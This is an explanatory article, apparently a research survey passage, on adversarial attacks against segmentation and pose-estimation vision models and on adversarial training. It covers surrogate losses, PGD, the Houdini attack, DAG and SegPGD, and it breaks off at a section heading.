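# Can robust training defend pose and segmentation models against attacks tuned to their task losses?

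## What do structured prediction models output, and how are they attacked and trained to resist?

Structured prediction models give many linked outputs at once. They might label every pixel in a photograph or locate every joint of the person in it, whereas an image classifier gives the whole photograph one label. Driving systems and medical imaging both rely on models that label pixels, so mistakes can have serious consequences. Like image classifiers, structured prediction models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but can ruin the output. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model partly or entirely on images altered this way.

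Attacks and defences both need a numerical objective to optimise. The metrics used to judge structured prediction models are very hard to optimise directly, so attackers and developers use surrogate losses instead, and they may choose different ones.

### A class for every pixel

Semantic segmentation means assigning each pixel of an image to a class such as road, person or background. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, took networks that classified whole images and converted them to produce a grid of class scores, which they then scaled up to the size of the input. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs, that makes 21 scores per pixel, one of them for background. Architectures have changed a great deal since then, but the form of the output has not. For pixel $a$ and $K$ classes the model gives raw scores $u_{a1},\dots,u_{aK}$,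 and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_{ak} = \frac{e^{u_{ak}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_{aj}}}$$

The predicted class $m_a$ is the class $k$ with the highest probability. This selection is an $\arg\max$ operation, which causes most of the problems described below.

The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of the $n$ pixels whose predicted class $m_a$ matches the true class $y_a$:

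$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(m_a = y_a)$$

The more common one is intersection over union (IoU). For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the pixels of that class that the model labels correctly, $FP_c$ the pixels it wrongly gives to that class, and $FN_c$ the pixels of that class it misses. Then

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \text{IoU}_c$$

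Evaluators usually pool the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, though some compute an mIoU for each image and average those.

A perfect prediction scores 1 on both measures, but the two scores can differ widely when a model makes mistakes. If an image has 90 background pixels and 10 object pixels, and the model labels all 100 as background, pixel accuracy is still 0.90. The background's IoU is $90/(90+10+0) = 0.90$ and the object's is $0/(0+0+10) = 0$, so mIoU, their mean, is only 0.45.

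Real photographs are similar to this toy example. About three quarters of the labelled pixels in Shelhamer and colleagues' training data were background, and a truncated version of their network that predicted from an early layer got 70.9% of pixels right with a mean IoU of only 9.2%. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) traces how the field dealt with pixel accuracy's bias towards common classes. The PASCAL VOC challenge moved to accuracy averaged over classes in 2007. That score does not count false positives, so a model could do well by predicting objects larger than they were, and the organisers switched to mIoU a year later.

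### A heatmap for every joint

2D human pose estimation is the task of finding the image coordinates of a person's joints, such as wrists, knees and shoulders. The dominant models produce one heatmap per joint, a coarse grid in which each cell holds something like the probability that the joint lies there. The joint's predicted position is the cell with the highest value. *On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation*, a 2023 paper, writes this as $\hat{p}_k = \arg\max(\hat{H}_k)$ for joint $k$ with heatmap $\hat{H}_k$, and uses the highest value as the model's confidence.

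During training, the target for each heatmap is a small Gaussian bump centred on the true joint. In *Stacked Hourglass Networks for Human Pose Estimation* (2016), an influential design, the bump has a standard deviation of one pixel. The bump is used because a single marked cell would leave the other 3,071 cells empty in a heatmap of the common 64 by 48 size. In *RSPose* (2025), Keles, Cetinkaya and colleagues trained the same pose model both ways and got an average precision, a standard pose score, of 67.7 with single-cell targets and 75.8 with bumps.

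The score that matters most for attacks on pose models is PCKh, the percentage of correct keypoints relative to head size. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, define it for $N$ joints with true positions $y_i$ and predicted positions $\hat{y}_i$ as

$$\text{PCKh}^{\alpha} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\|y_i - \hat{y}_i\| < \alpha h\right)$$

where $h$ is the size of the person's head in the image and $\alpha$ is nearly always 0.5. If the head is 40 pixels long, a wrist prediction 19 pixels off counts as correct and one 21 pixels off counts as wrong. One that lands 200 pixels away counts as exactly as wrong as the one at 21.

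### Why nobody trains on these scores directly

Neural networks learn by following gradients. The training procedure computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. This works only if the error responds to tiny changes, and neither IoU nor PCKh does.

If a model gives an object pixel a probability of 0.40 for "object" and 0.60 for "background", raising the object probability to 0.41 leaves the predicted label as "background". Every count in the IoU formula stays the same, so the gradient is zero. When the object probability passes 0.50, the label flips and the score jumps, so the gradient does not exist at that point. Heatmaps behave the same way, since a joint's predicted position doesn't change until another cell exceeds the current peak, and PCKh adds a second step at its distance threshold. Croce, Singh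 and Hein (2023) also point out in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that the usual mIoU depends on the predictions for all test images together, so it cannot be optimised one image at a time.

Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that tends to fall as the real score improves. In segmentation this is usually the cross-entropy averaged over pixels,

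$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} \log p_{a y_a}$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to the true class of each pixel. In pose estimation it is typically the mean squared error between the predicted heatmap $\hat{H}$ and the target heatmap $H$, both of width $W$ and height $V$:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{WV}\sum_{x=1}^{W}\sum_{y=1}^{V}\left(\hat{H}(x,y) - H(x,y)\right)^2$$

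A surrogate loss can rank two models in the opposite order from the score. Suppose two models segment the 100-pixel image from earlier. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 at every background pixel but only 0.45 at the 10 object pixels, so it misses the object. Model B gives the true class 0.60 at every pixel, so it labels the whole image correctly. Model A has a much lower average cross-entropy, about 0.09 compared with 0.51 for B, but its mIoU is only 0.45, while B's is 1.

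That example is contrived, but the effect also appears in experiments. Berman, Rannen Triki and Blaschko (2017), in *The Lovász-Softmax loss*, fine-tuned a network to segment single object classes on PASCAL VOC, once with cross-entropy and once with a surrogate they derived from IoU. Training on the surrogate gave a worse cross-entropy on validation images (7.91 against 6.84) but a better IoU (80.5% against 77.1%). For pose, *Heatmap Distribution Matching for Human Pose Estimation* (2022) shows a pair of heatmaps in which the one with the lower squared error puts the joint in the wrong place. This can happen because squared error sums over the whole grid, most of which is empty background.

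Closer surrogates exist. The soft Jaccard loss replaces the pixel counts in IoU with sums of probabilities. In *Jaccard Metric Losses*, Wang, Ning and Blaschko (2023) found that adding a loss of this family to cross-entropy typically raised mIoU by more than two points on three standard datasets. For pose models, *3D Human Pose Estimation with 2D Marginal Heatmaps* (2018) describes soft-argmax, a differentiable replacement for the peak-picking step that puts the loss on the joint's coordinates rather than on the heatmap. Neither method removes the gap between loss and metric. Soft IoU equals real IoU only when all probabilities are 0 or 1, and it still ranks models A and B above in the wrong order, with soft mIoUs of about 0.67 and 0.35.

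### Attacks

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an input $x$ that an attacker chooses so as to make the model's output wrong. To keep it small, the attacker accepts a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the true output and $L$ for the attack loss, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $\delta$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, use 8/255 and describe it as general practice. Under that budget a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

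An attacker raises the loss to get any wrong output (an untargeted attack), or puts a particular wrong output in place of $y$ and lowers the loss to get that output (a targeted attack). Croce and colleagues show a targeted attack that pushes pixels towards the class "grass" or "sky". A budget of 2/255 was enough to completely change an ordinary model's segmentation map.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model or build a perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. White-box attacks are much stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) hardened a classifier for CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs. It kept 46% accuracy against their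 strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box attacks. Most robustness tests therefore assume the white-box case, because a model that resists attacks only while its weights are secret has not been shown to be robust.

The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the image, or from a random point within the budget, it repeats one step:

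$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the attack loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original to that limit. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a pixel value of 120 that keeps moving up reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128.

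Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that PGD was close to the best an attacker could do with gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But the images came from two classification datasets, and the loss was cross-entropy. An attack on a segmentation model has to flip 100,000 or more decisions per image with a single perturbation, rather than just one. The perturbation that gives the highest cross-entropy also need not give the lowest mIoU, as models A and B show.

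### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

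In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current model for each batch, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The next batch needs new perturbations because the old ones were tuned to the earlier weights.

Adversarial training with $k$ attack steps takes roughly $k+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. A five-step attack therefore multiplies the computation by about six. Croce and colleagues found that segmentation models also needed more passes over the data, on top of up to five attack steps. Their attacks for testing the finished models run for 300 iterations. Using those in training would take around 300 times as much computation as ordinary training, so models are trained against much weaker attacks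 than those used to test them.

In theory, adversarial training offers something close to a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues argue that if the loss stays small for every perturbation within the budget, no allowed attack can fool the model. This works for a classifier, because a small enough cross-entropy means a correct label. For a segmentation model, the loss is an average over pixels, so it must be far smaller to guarantee that every label is correct. A mislabelled pixel has a probability of at most one half on its true class, so it contributes at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the sum. To rule out even one wrong pixel among 100,000, the average loss has to stay below about 0.000007. Real models are far from meeting this requirement. On clean PASCAL VOC images, Croce and colleagues' ordinary model and their hardened one both mislabel about 7% of pixels. Above that threshold, the average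 loss doesn't determine which pixels are wrong, and mIoU depends heavily on which ones they are.

The developer chooses the loss $L$ in the min-max formula, usually cross-entropy or squared error. An attacker can choose a different one, and since the Houdini attack of 2017 the options have included losses tuned to mIoU or PCKh. Cisse and colleagues noted at the time that the link between surrogate and task loss was well established for classification, but not assured for the surrogates commonly used in structured prediction. This leaves open whether training a model against perturbations that raise one loss also protects it from an attacker who maximises another, closer to the evaluation metric.

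## How does the Houdini attack aim at the task loss?

The task loss is the error on which a model is ultimately judged, such as one minus mIoU or the share of misplaced joints. It gives an attacker no useful gradient, so Cisse and colleagues designed Houdini, a substitute loss with a usable gradient that is based on whichever task loss the attacker chooses. They presented it as the first attack on any gradient-based model that was tailored to the task loss.

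The formula comes from research on training, where developers face the same obstacle when they try to lower a task loss. Houdini borrows heavily from several training methods that Joseph Keshet, one of its four authors, had helped develop for that problem.

### Origins in training

Suppose a model gives a score $g_\theta(x,y)$ to every possible answer $y$ to an input $x$, and outputs the answer with the highest score, $\hat{y}$. An answer might be a whole segmentation map or the position of one joint. For any single input, the task loss $\ell(\hat{y},y)$ has no useful gradient.

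McAllester, Hazan and Keshet (2010), in *Direct Loss Minimization for Structured Prediction*, showed that a gradient nevertheless exists on average. A small change to the weights flips the output only for the few inputs that lie close to a decision boundary. Averaged over a continuous range of inputs, the task loss therefore changes smoothly. For a linear model with weights $w$ and features $\phi$, they proved that

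$$\nabla_w \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat{y},y)\right] = \lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x,y_{\text{direct}}) - \phi(x,\hat{y})\right], \qquad y_{\text{direct}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{y}} \left[w \cdot \phi(x,\tilde{y}) + \eta\,\ell(\tilde{y},y)\right]$$

Here $y_{\text{direct}}$ is the answer that scores highest when every answer gets a small bonus for being wrong. The learner moves the weights away from the features of that worse answer. McAllester and colleagues tested the method on matching speech recordings to their phonemes, with a task loss that counted phoneme boundaries placed more than 10 milliseconds off. This loss is a threshold count, much like PCKh. Their model placed 86.0% of boundaries within 10 milliseconds, while the best earlier result in their comparison was 80.0%. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (2015) extended the method to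 deep networks.

Direct loss minimisation is hard to use in an attack. Its theorem relies on an average over many inputs, while an attacker usually perturbs one image at a time. Finding $y_{\text{direct}}$ also requires a search over all possible answers that includes the task loss, which is hard for a metric like mIoU that doesn't split into a sum over pixels. Cisse and colleagues added that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

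The structured probit loss gets its smoothness from noise in the weights instead:

$$\ell_{\text{probit}}(w,x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[\ell(\hat{y}_{w+\nu}(x),\, y)\right]$$

The learner adds random normal noise $\nu$ to the weights many times, records the prediction each time, and averages the task loss. This works even for a single input. *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss* (McAllester and Keshet, 2011) proved that training on this average, with suitable regularisation and unlimited data, approaches the lowest task loss that any linear model with the same features can reach. No convex surrogate has that property. The guarantee applies only to linear models that keep the noise in their weights, so it does not carry over to an attack on a deep network.

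It takes a lot of computation, because a stable gradient requires hundreds or thousands of predictions per step. Cisse and colleagues tried it as an attack on speech recognition, using 20 noisy copies of the network and therefore 20 times the computation. At the same perturbation size, it produced a character error rate of 5.97%, compared with 4.50% for Houdini. But listeners could tell every altered recording from the original, because the noise in the weights seemed to produce white noise in the sound.

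When there are only two possible answers and the features have unit length, the probit loss reduces to the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the margin by which the true answer outscores the other. *Risk Minimization in Structured Prediction using Orbit Loss* (Karmon and Keshet, 2015) applies this probability to the true answer and the model's prediction, then multiplies it by the task loss. The resulting orbit loss needs one prediction per update and can use IoU without approximating it. Houdini is almost the same expression, except that a neural network computes the scores and the attacker changes the image rather than the weights.

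### The loss and its gradient

Houdini depends on the margin $m$, the lead of the true answer over $\hat{y}$:

$$m = g_\theta(x,y) - g_\theta(x,\hat{y})$$

Cisse and colleagues multiply the task loss by a probability that depends on this margin:

$$\ell_H = \Pr(\gamma > m)\;\ell(\hat{y},y), \qquad \gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The first factor is the probability that a standard normal variable $\gamma$ exceeds $m$. It is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores, close to 0 when the true answer scores much higher, and close to 1 when $\hat{y}$ scores much higher.

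A probability is at most 1, so the product can't exceed $\ell(\hat{y},y)$, which makes Houdini a lower bound on the task loss. It approaches the task loss as the wrong answer's score rises further above the correct answer's. A lower bound is useful to an attacker because a high Houdini loss means the task loss is at least as high. A defender would want an upper bound.

This argument assumes that $\hat{y}$ is the model's actual output. If that output is correct, then $\hat{y} = y$ and the task loss is zero, which makes Houdini's gradient zero, so an attack would never start. Cisse and colleagues therefore let an untargeted attacker replace $\hat{y}$ with a rival answer, such as the second-highest scorer. The bound then applies to the task loss the model would have if it output the rival, which can be higher than its current task loss. For example, a model that handles an image perfectly has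 a task loss of 0 but may still have a Houdini loss of 0.2.

The gradient has a short formula. Raising the rival's score changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ell_H}{\partial g_\theta(x,\hat{y})} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-m^2/2}\, \ell(\hat{y},y)$$

and raising the true answer's score changes it at the same rate with a minus sign. All other answers have a derivative of zero. Backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

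$$\nabla_x \ell_H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-m^2/2}\, \ell(\hat{y},y)\,\left[\nabla_x g_\theta(x,\hat{y}) - \nabla_x g_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

An attacker who follows the gradient up raises the rival's score and lowers the true answer's. In a targeted attack, $y$ is the answer the attacker wants, $\hat{y}$ is the current output, and the attacker follows the gradient down instead.

Suppose the rival would cause a task loss of 0.4, and the true answer leads by 0, 1 or 3.

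| Margin in favour of the truth | Probability | Houdini loss | Size of the gradient on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.063 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 |

The Houdini gradient at a margin of 3 is about 1/90 of its size at a margin of 0. If an attack adds up the Houdini losses of many joints or pixels, the ones that the model confidently gets right hardly affect the next step. The formula depends on $m^2$, so the gradient is just as small when a wrong answer leads by 3, and outputs that are already wrong by that much hardly affect the step either. With cross-entropy and two possible answers, the gradient at a margin of 3 is about a tenth of its size at a tie, but it is nearly twice its size at a tie when the wrong answer leads by 3.

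The steep fall can also make an attack fail. If a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 10, every prediction stays the same, but a margin of 3 becomes a margin of 30. The exponential factor is then around $10^{-195}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The orbit loss partly avoids this because, unlike Houdini, it divides the margin by the length of the feature difference. Cisse and colleagues expected the networks they wanted to fool to have small margins, which keep the exponential factor close to 1.

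### Choosing the rival for pose

For each joint, Cisse and colleagues choose the best-scoring location outside the PCKh radius $\alpha h$, which is half the head size:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\tilde{y}:\, \|\tilde{p}-p\| > \alpha h} g_\theta(x,\tilde{y})$$

Here $p$ is the true position and $\tilde{p}$ is the position that the candidate answer $\tilde{y}$ gives. If the head is 40 pixels long, the rule excludes everything within 20 pixels of the joint. A location 15 pixels away may well have a higher score than anything further out, but moving the joint there would leave PCKh unchanged.

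Suppose the heatmap for the right wrist has its main peak in the correct place and a smaller one on the left wrist, 70 pixels away. The left wrist becomes the rival, and the attacker raises the heatmap there and lowers it at the right wrist until the left wrist has the larger peak. Cisse and colleagues reported that the poses predicted for attacked images still looked plausible overall, with mistakes typical of pose models, such as swapping left and right limbs or combining joints from several people.

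### Does Houdini attack the metric directly?

Once the attacker has settled on a rival $\hat{y}$, the task loss $\ell(\hat{y},y)$ is a constant in Houdini's gradient formula. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the length of the gradient but doesn't change its direction. The formula therefore supports a weaker claim than Cisse and colleagues make when they describe Houdini's adversarial examples as "directly tailored for the task loss of interest".

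Most attacks use only the gradient's direction. PGD keeps the sign of each component, and the pose attack in the Houdini paper divides the gradient by its length before each step. With a single pair of answers, the attacker would therefore get the same perturbation from any positive task loss. The exponential factor also cancels, so raising $g_\theta(x,\hat{y}) - g_\theta(x,y)$ would produce the same perturbation, as long as the gradient hasn't rounded to zero.

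The task loss matters more in training than in an attack on one image, because the learner fits one set of weights to many examples. In the orbit loss, mistakes with a higher task loss get larger updates. The attacker has no other examples to weigh against the image.

The factor could still matter in an attack that sums over several pairs of answers with different task losses. But PCKh counts the same error for every joint outside the radius, so all the joints in a pose attack get the same factor. In segmentation, a Houdini loss for the whole map applies one factor to all the pixels, so the 10 object pixels in the earlier 100-pixel image get no extra weight, although they account for half of the image's mIoU.

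The metric can therefore influence the attack mainly through the choice of rival. For pose it does, because the rule for choosing the rival includes the PCKh radius. For segmentation it is hard to tell, because Cisse and colleagues don't explain how they chose the rival map in untargeted attacks or how they scored a whole map. Their general suggestion, the second-highest-scoring output, would be a poor choice, because if a map's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, the second-highest-scoring map differs from the highest at only one pixel.

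### Results on pose estimation

Cisse and colleagues attacked a stacked hourglass network on 3,000 validation images from MPII, a standard pose dataset. They compared Houdini with an attack that raised the network's training loss, the mean squared error between heatmaps. They took steps of a fixed length until the attack stopped improving.

The preprint reports that Houdini brought PCKh to 0 in about 100 iterations, while squared error failed to do so even in 300. The published version gives more exact figures: after 100 iterations, PCKh fell from 89.4 to 0.57 with Houdini and to 24.12 with squared error. Since every step was equally long, Houdini's advantage can't come from a larger gradient.

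A likelier reason is that squared error can rise a lot without moving any predicted joint. In a 64 by 48 heatmap that matches its target perfectly, with a bump of height 1 and a standard deviation of one cell, adding 0.05 to every cell raises the summed squared error by about 7.7 and leaves the predicted joint where it was. Moving the bump to the far side of the image raises the error by only about 6.3, but turns a correct joint into a miss. An attacker who tries to increase squared error may therefore use much of the perturbation on changes that don't move any joint.

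Cisse and colleagues also measured how visible the perturbations were, using the root of the mean squared change to the pixels, which they call perceptibility. Perturbations with lower values are harder to see. The table gives perceptibility at an intermediate point, when PCKh had reached 50 or mIoU had halved, and at the end of the attack, which came at convergence or after 300 iterations.

| Attack | Training loss, intermediate | Houdini, intermediate | Training loss, end | Houdini, end |
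|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

For untargeted pose attacks, the final perturbation size was 0.0048 with Houdini and 0.0093 with squared error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, those are typical changes of about 1.2 and 2.4 on the 255 scale. This comparison somewhat favors Houdini, because the squared-error attack could keep adding to its perturbation while it failed to reach zero. At the intermediate stage, where both attacks had done equal damage, Houdini's perturbation was about 23% smaller.

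In the targeted attacks, Cisse and colleagues paired photographs and tried to make the network output each person's pose for the other photograph. This worked even when one person was standing and the other was horizontal. The published examples reproduce 87.5% to 100% of the target joints after 435 to 1,000 iterations. Houdini had only a small advantage at the end, when the perceptibilities were 0.0079 and 0.0089, and practically no advantage at the intermediate point.

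### Results on segmentation and speech

For segmentation, Cisse and colleagues attacked Dilation10, a network trained on the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes, and compared Houdini with cross-entropy. An earlier segmentation attack by Xie and colleagues had also relied on the training loss. Houdini halved the mIoU with a perceptibility of 0.0026, about 30% lower than the 0.0037 that cross-entropy needed. At the end of the untargeted attacks, Houdini's perceptibility was about 19% lower. The table of results doesn't give the final mIoU for either attack, so it supports the claim that Houdini's perturbations are less visible, but not that they do more damage.

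The targeted attacks made the network output the segmentation of a different street scene, or an arbitrary map shaped like a minion, a cartoon character. Houdini had an advantage over cross-entropy before convergence, but not at convergence (0.0392 for Houdini and 0.0389 for cross-entropy). One plausible explanation is that a targeted attacker has to change every pixel that differs from the chosen map, so both losses push the same pixels towards the same classes.

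Houdini's largest gains came in speech recognition. On a network based on the DeepSpeech 2 design, with a perturbation limit of 0.05, Houdini produced a word error rate of 46.5%, while the training loss produced 20%. But the rival transcription was always "Forty Two", so the word error rate had no influence on the perturbation under the sign steps the paper describes for this kind of limit. The result is good evidence that the training loss was a weak attack loss, but it provides little evidence about the benefit of including the metric.

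The conference reviewers of the paper by Cisse and colleagues had similar doubts about the image results. One concluded from the tables that the losses performed similarly, and another saw a clear advantage in speech but no huge difference on images. The published version drops the table of pose perceptibilities and adds the PCKh figures of 0.57 and 24.12, which are stronger evidence for Houdini on pose.

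Cisse and colleagues did not compare Houdini with the plain score margin, $g_\theta(x,\hat{y}) - g_\theta(x,y)$, a comparison that would have shown how much Houdini's other factors contribute. Their baselines were the losses used to train each network, plus the probit loss for speech. Researchers have since designed stronger attack losses for segmentation.

The Houdini paper also tested no defence. It presented adversarial examples as a tool for improving robustness as well as measuring it, but every network it attacked was an ordinary model from 2017 or earlier. Robustness tests now usually set a fixed limit on the change to any pixel, but the paper's image experiments did not. A small average change can include large changes to a few pixels, so the perceptibility figures can't be converted into results at a per-pixel limit such as 8/255.

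## Which attack losses do most damage to segmentation models?

Houdini multiplies the loss of a whole segmentation map by one factor, so the task loss doesn't affect which pixels the attacker works on. Researchers have since concentrated on how to choose those pixels. Most of their attacks still take PGD steps and use some form of cross-entropy, but they weight some pixels more than others.

The weights matter because one perturbation has to flip 100,000 pixels or more. Some pixels flip within a few steps. The attacker then gains nothing by pushing them further, but can't ignore them because they may flip back.

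### Why cross-entropy is a weak attack loss

PGD follows the gradient of the total loss with respect to the image $x$. Each pixel $a$ contributes to that gradient through its scores $u_{a1},\dots,u_{aK}$:

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a, y_a) = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\,\nabla_x u_{ak}$$

The derivatives $\partial L/\partial u_{ak}$ determine how strongly pixel $a$ influences the step. For cross-entropy they equal $p_{ak}$ for each wrong class and $p_{ak}-1$ for the true class. Croce and colleagues used this to bound the length of the gradient at a single pixel, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class:

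$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{\text{CE}}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls towards 0, so the pixels the model already gets most wrong have the most influence on the next step.

Suppose one pixel has a true-class probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, with all the remaining probability on a single rival class. The gradient has length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$, which is 0.14 for the correct pixel and 1.27 for the wrong one. The wrong pixel has nine times the influence, although it is already misclassified. If 60% of an image's pixels are like the wrong one and 40% are like the correct one, about 93% of the total influence comes from pixels the attacker no longer needs to change.

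The value of the loss is just as misleading. Lowering the true-class probability of an already misclassified pixel from 0.1 to 0.001 raises its cross-entropy by 4.6 but changes no label. A correctly classified pixel can flip when that probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which raises the loss by only 0.4.

A segmentation model makes a decision at every pixel, so an attack has to continue after some pixels are wrong, whereas an attack on an image classifier is finished once its one decision flips. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked the loss during attacks on segmentation models and found that pixels the model already misclassified accounted for most of it. The attack therefore makes slow progress on the pixels that are still correct, which is why attacks with cross-entropy need so many steps.

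### Why segmentation models once looked robust

A slow attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *TsallisPGD* that early slow attacks led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently harder to fool than image classifiers. They cite *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017).

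Arnab and colleagues described some segmentation architectures as inherently more robust than others. Networks with residual connections held up better than older chain-like ones, and a version of DeepLab that processes an image at several scales held up best. But their results give little reason to think any of these models was safe. On Cityscapes, single-step attacks reduced the IoU to as little as 0.8% of its original value.

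In Gu and colleagues' different account, the belief was about black-box attacks, because Arnab and colleagues had found that perturbations lost much of their effect when the image was rescaled or otherwise transformed. Gu and colleagues say their 2021 work, which showed how to make perturbations transfer better between models, ended this belief.

Running white-box PGD for more steps was enough to break ordinary models. Gu and colleagues used 100 steps of plain cross-entropy with a budget of 8/255 to reduce the mIoU of an ordinary PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, to 3.4% on PASCAL VOC and 0.3% on Cityscapes. Any reasonable loss defeats such a model at that budget. The choice of loss matters much more at small budgets and against hardened models, where a weak attack can leave much of the mIoU intact.

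### Leaving out the pixels that are already wrong

The simplest remedy is to drop a pixel from the loss once it is wrong. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, did this in an attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). They assign each true class a random wrong class, so that all "dog" pixels might get the target "train". At each step they add up the gradient of

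$$u_{a,\text{wrong}} - u_{a,\text{true}}$$

over the pixels that are still correct, and scale the result so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on the 255 scale. The attack ends when no correct pixels remain or after 200 steps. Its loss is the plain score margin that Houdini also contains, rather than the cross-entropy used in training. A margin has the same gradient at every level of confidence, so a correct pixel at 0.99 counts as much as one at 0.55.

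DAG lowered the mIoU of an early segmentation network on PASCAL VOC from 65.5% to 4.1%. Xie and colleagues did not attack background pixels, to keep the code simple, which probably explains most of the remaining mIoU. If all 20 object classes had an IoU of zero and background kept 85%, the mean over 21 classes would be 4.0%. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, mIoU returned to 65.5%, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern, not its size. DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, so these figures are hard to compare with results at 8/255.

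Fooling every pixel is harder than these results suggest. Xie and colleagues reported that fewer than 1% of images still had correct pixels after the last step. But Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that the attack rarely succeeds completely on a dataset like Cityscapes, even after hundreds of steps. The DAG code that Xie and colleagues released stops once 99% of the pixels are wrong.

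Croce and colleagues applied the same idea to cross-entropy. Their masked cross-entropy is

$$L_{\text{MCE}} = \mathbb{1}(m_a = y_a)\; L_{\text{CE}}$$

where $m_a$ is the predicted class, so the loss is zero for every wrong pixel.

A loss that masks out misclassified pixels does nothing to keep them misclassified. Later steps target only the pixels that are still correct, and may accidentally make a misclassified pixel correct again. That pixel then re-enters the loss and the attack flips it again, so the attack can oscillate.

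SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues designed, avoids this by bringing the wrong pixels back gradually. At step $t$ of $T$, correct pixels get the weight $1-\lambda$ and wrong ones get $\lambda$, with

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

In a run of 100 steps, $\lambda$ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at the last. Ignoring misclassified pixels is fairly safe at the start, because the model already gets them wrong on the clean image and a small perturbation rarely corrects them. By the end all pixels have almost equal weight, and the loss is nearly the same as cross-entropy. Gu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic and an exponential schedule, which worked about as well. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 worked less well.

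The schedule's focus on correct pixels ends sooner than the weights suggest. Before weighting, a wrong pixel with a true-class probability of 0.1 has nine times the influence of a correct one at 0.9. Their weighted influence is therefore equal when $\lambda$ reaches 0.1, a fifth of the way through the attack, and the wrong pixel has more influence for the remaining four fifths.

### Weights that change smoothly with confidence

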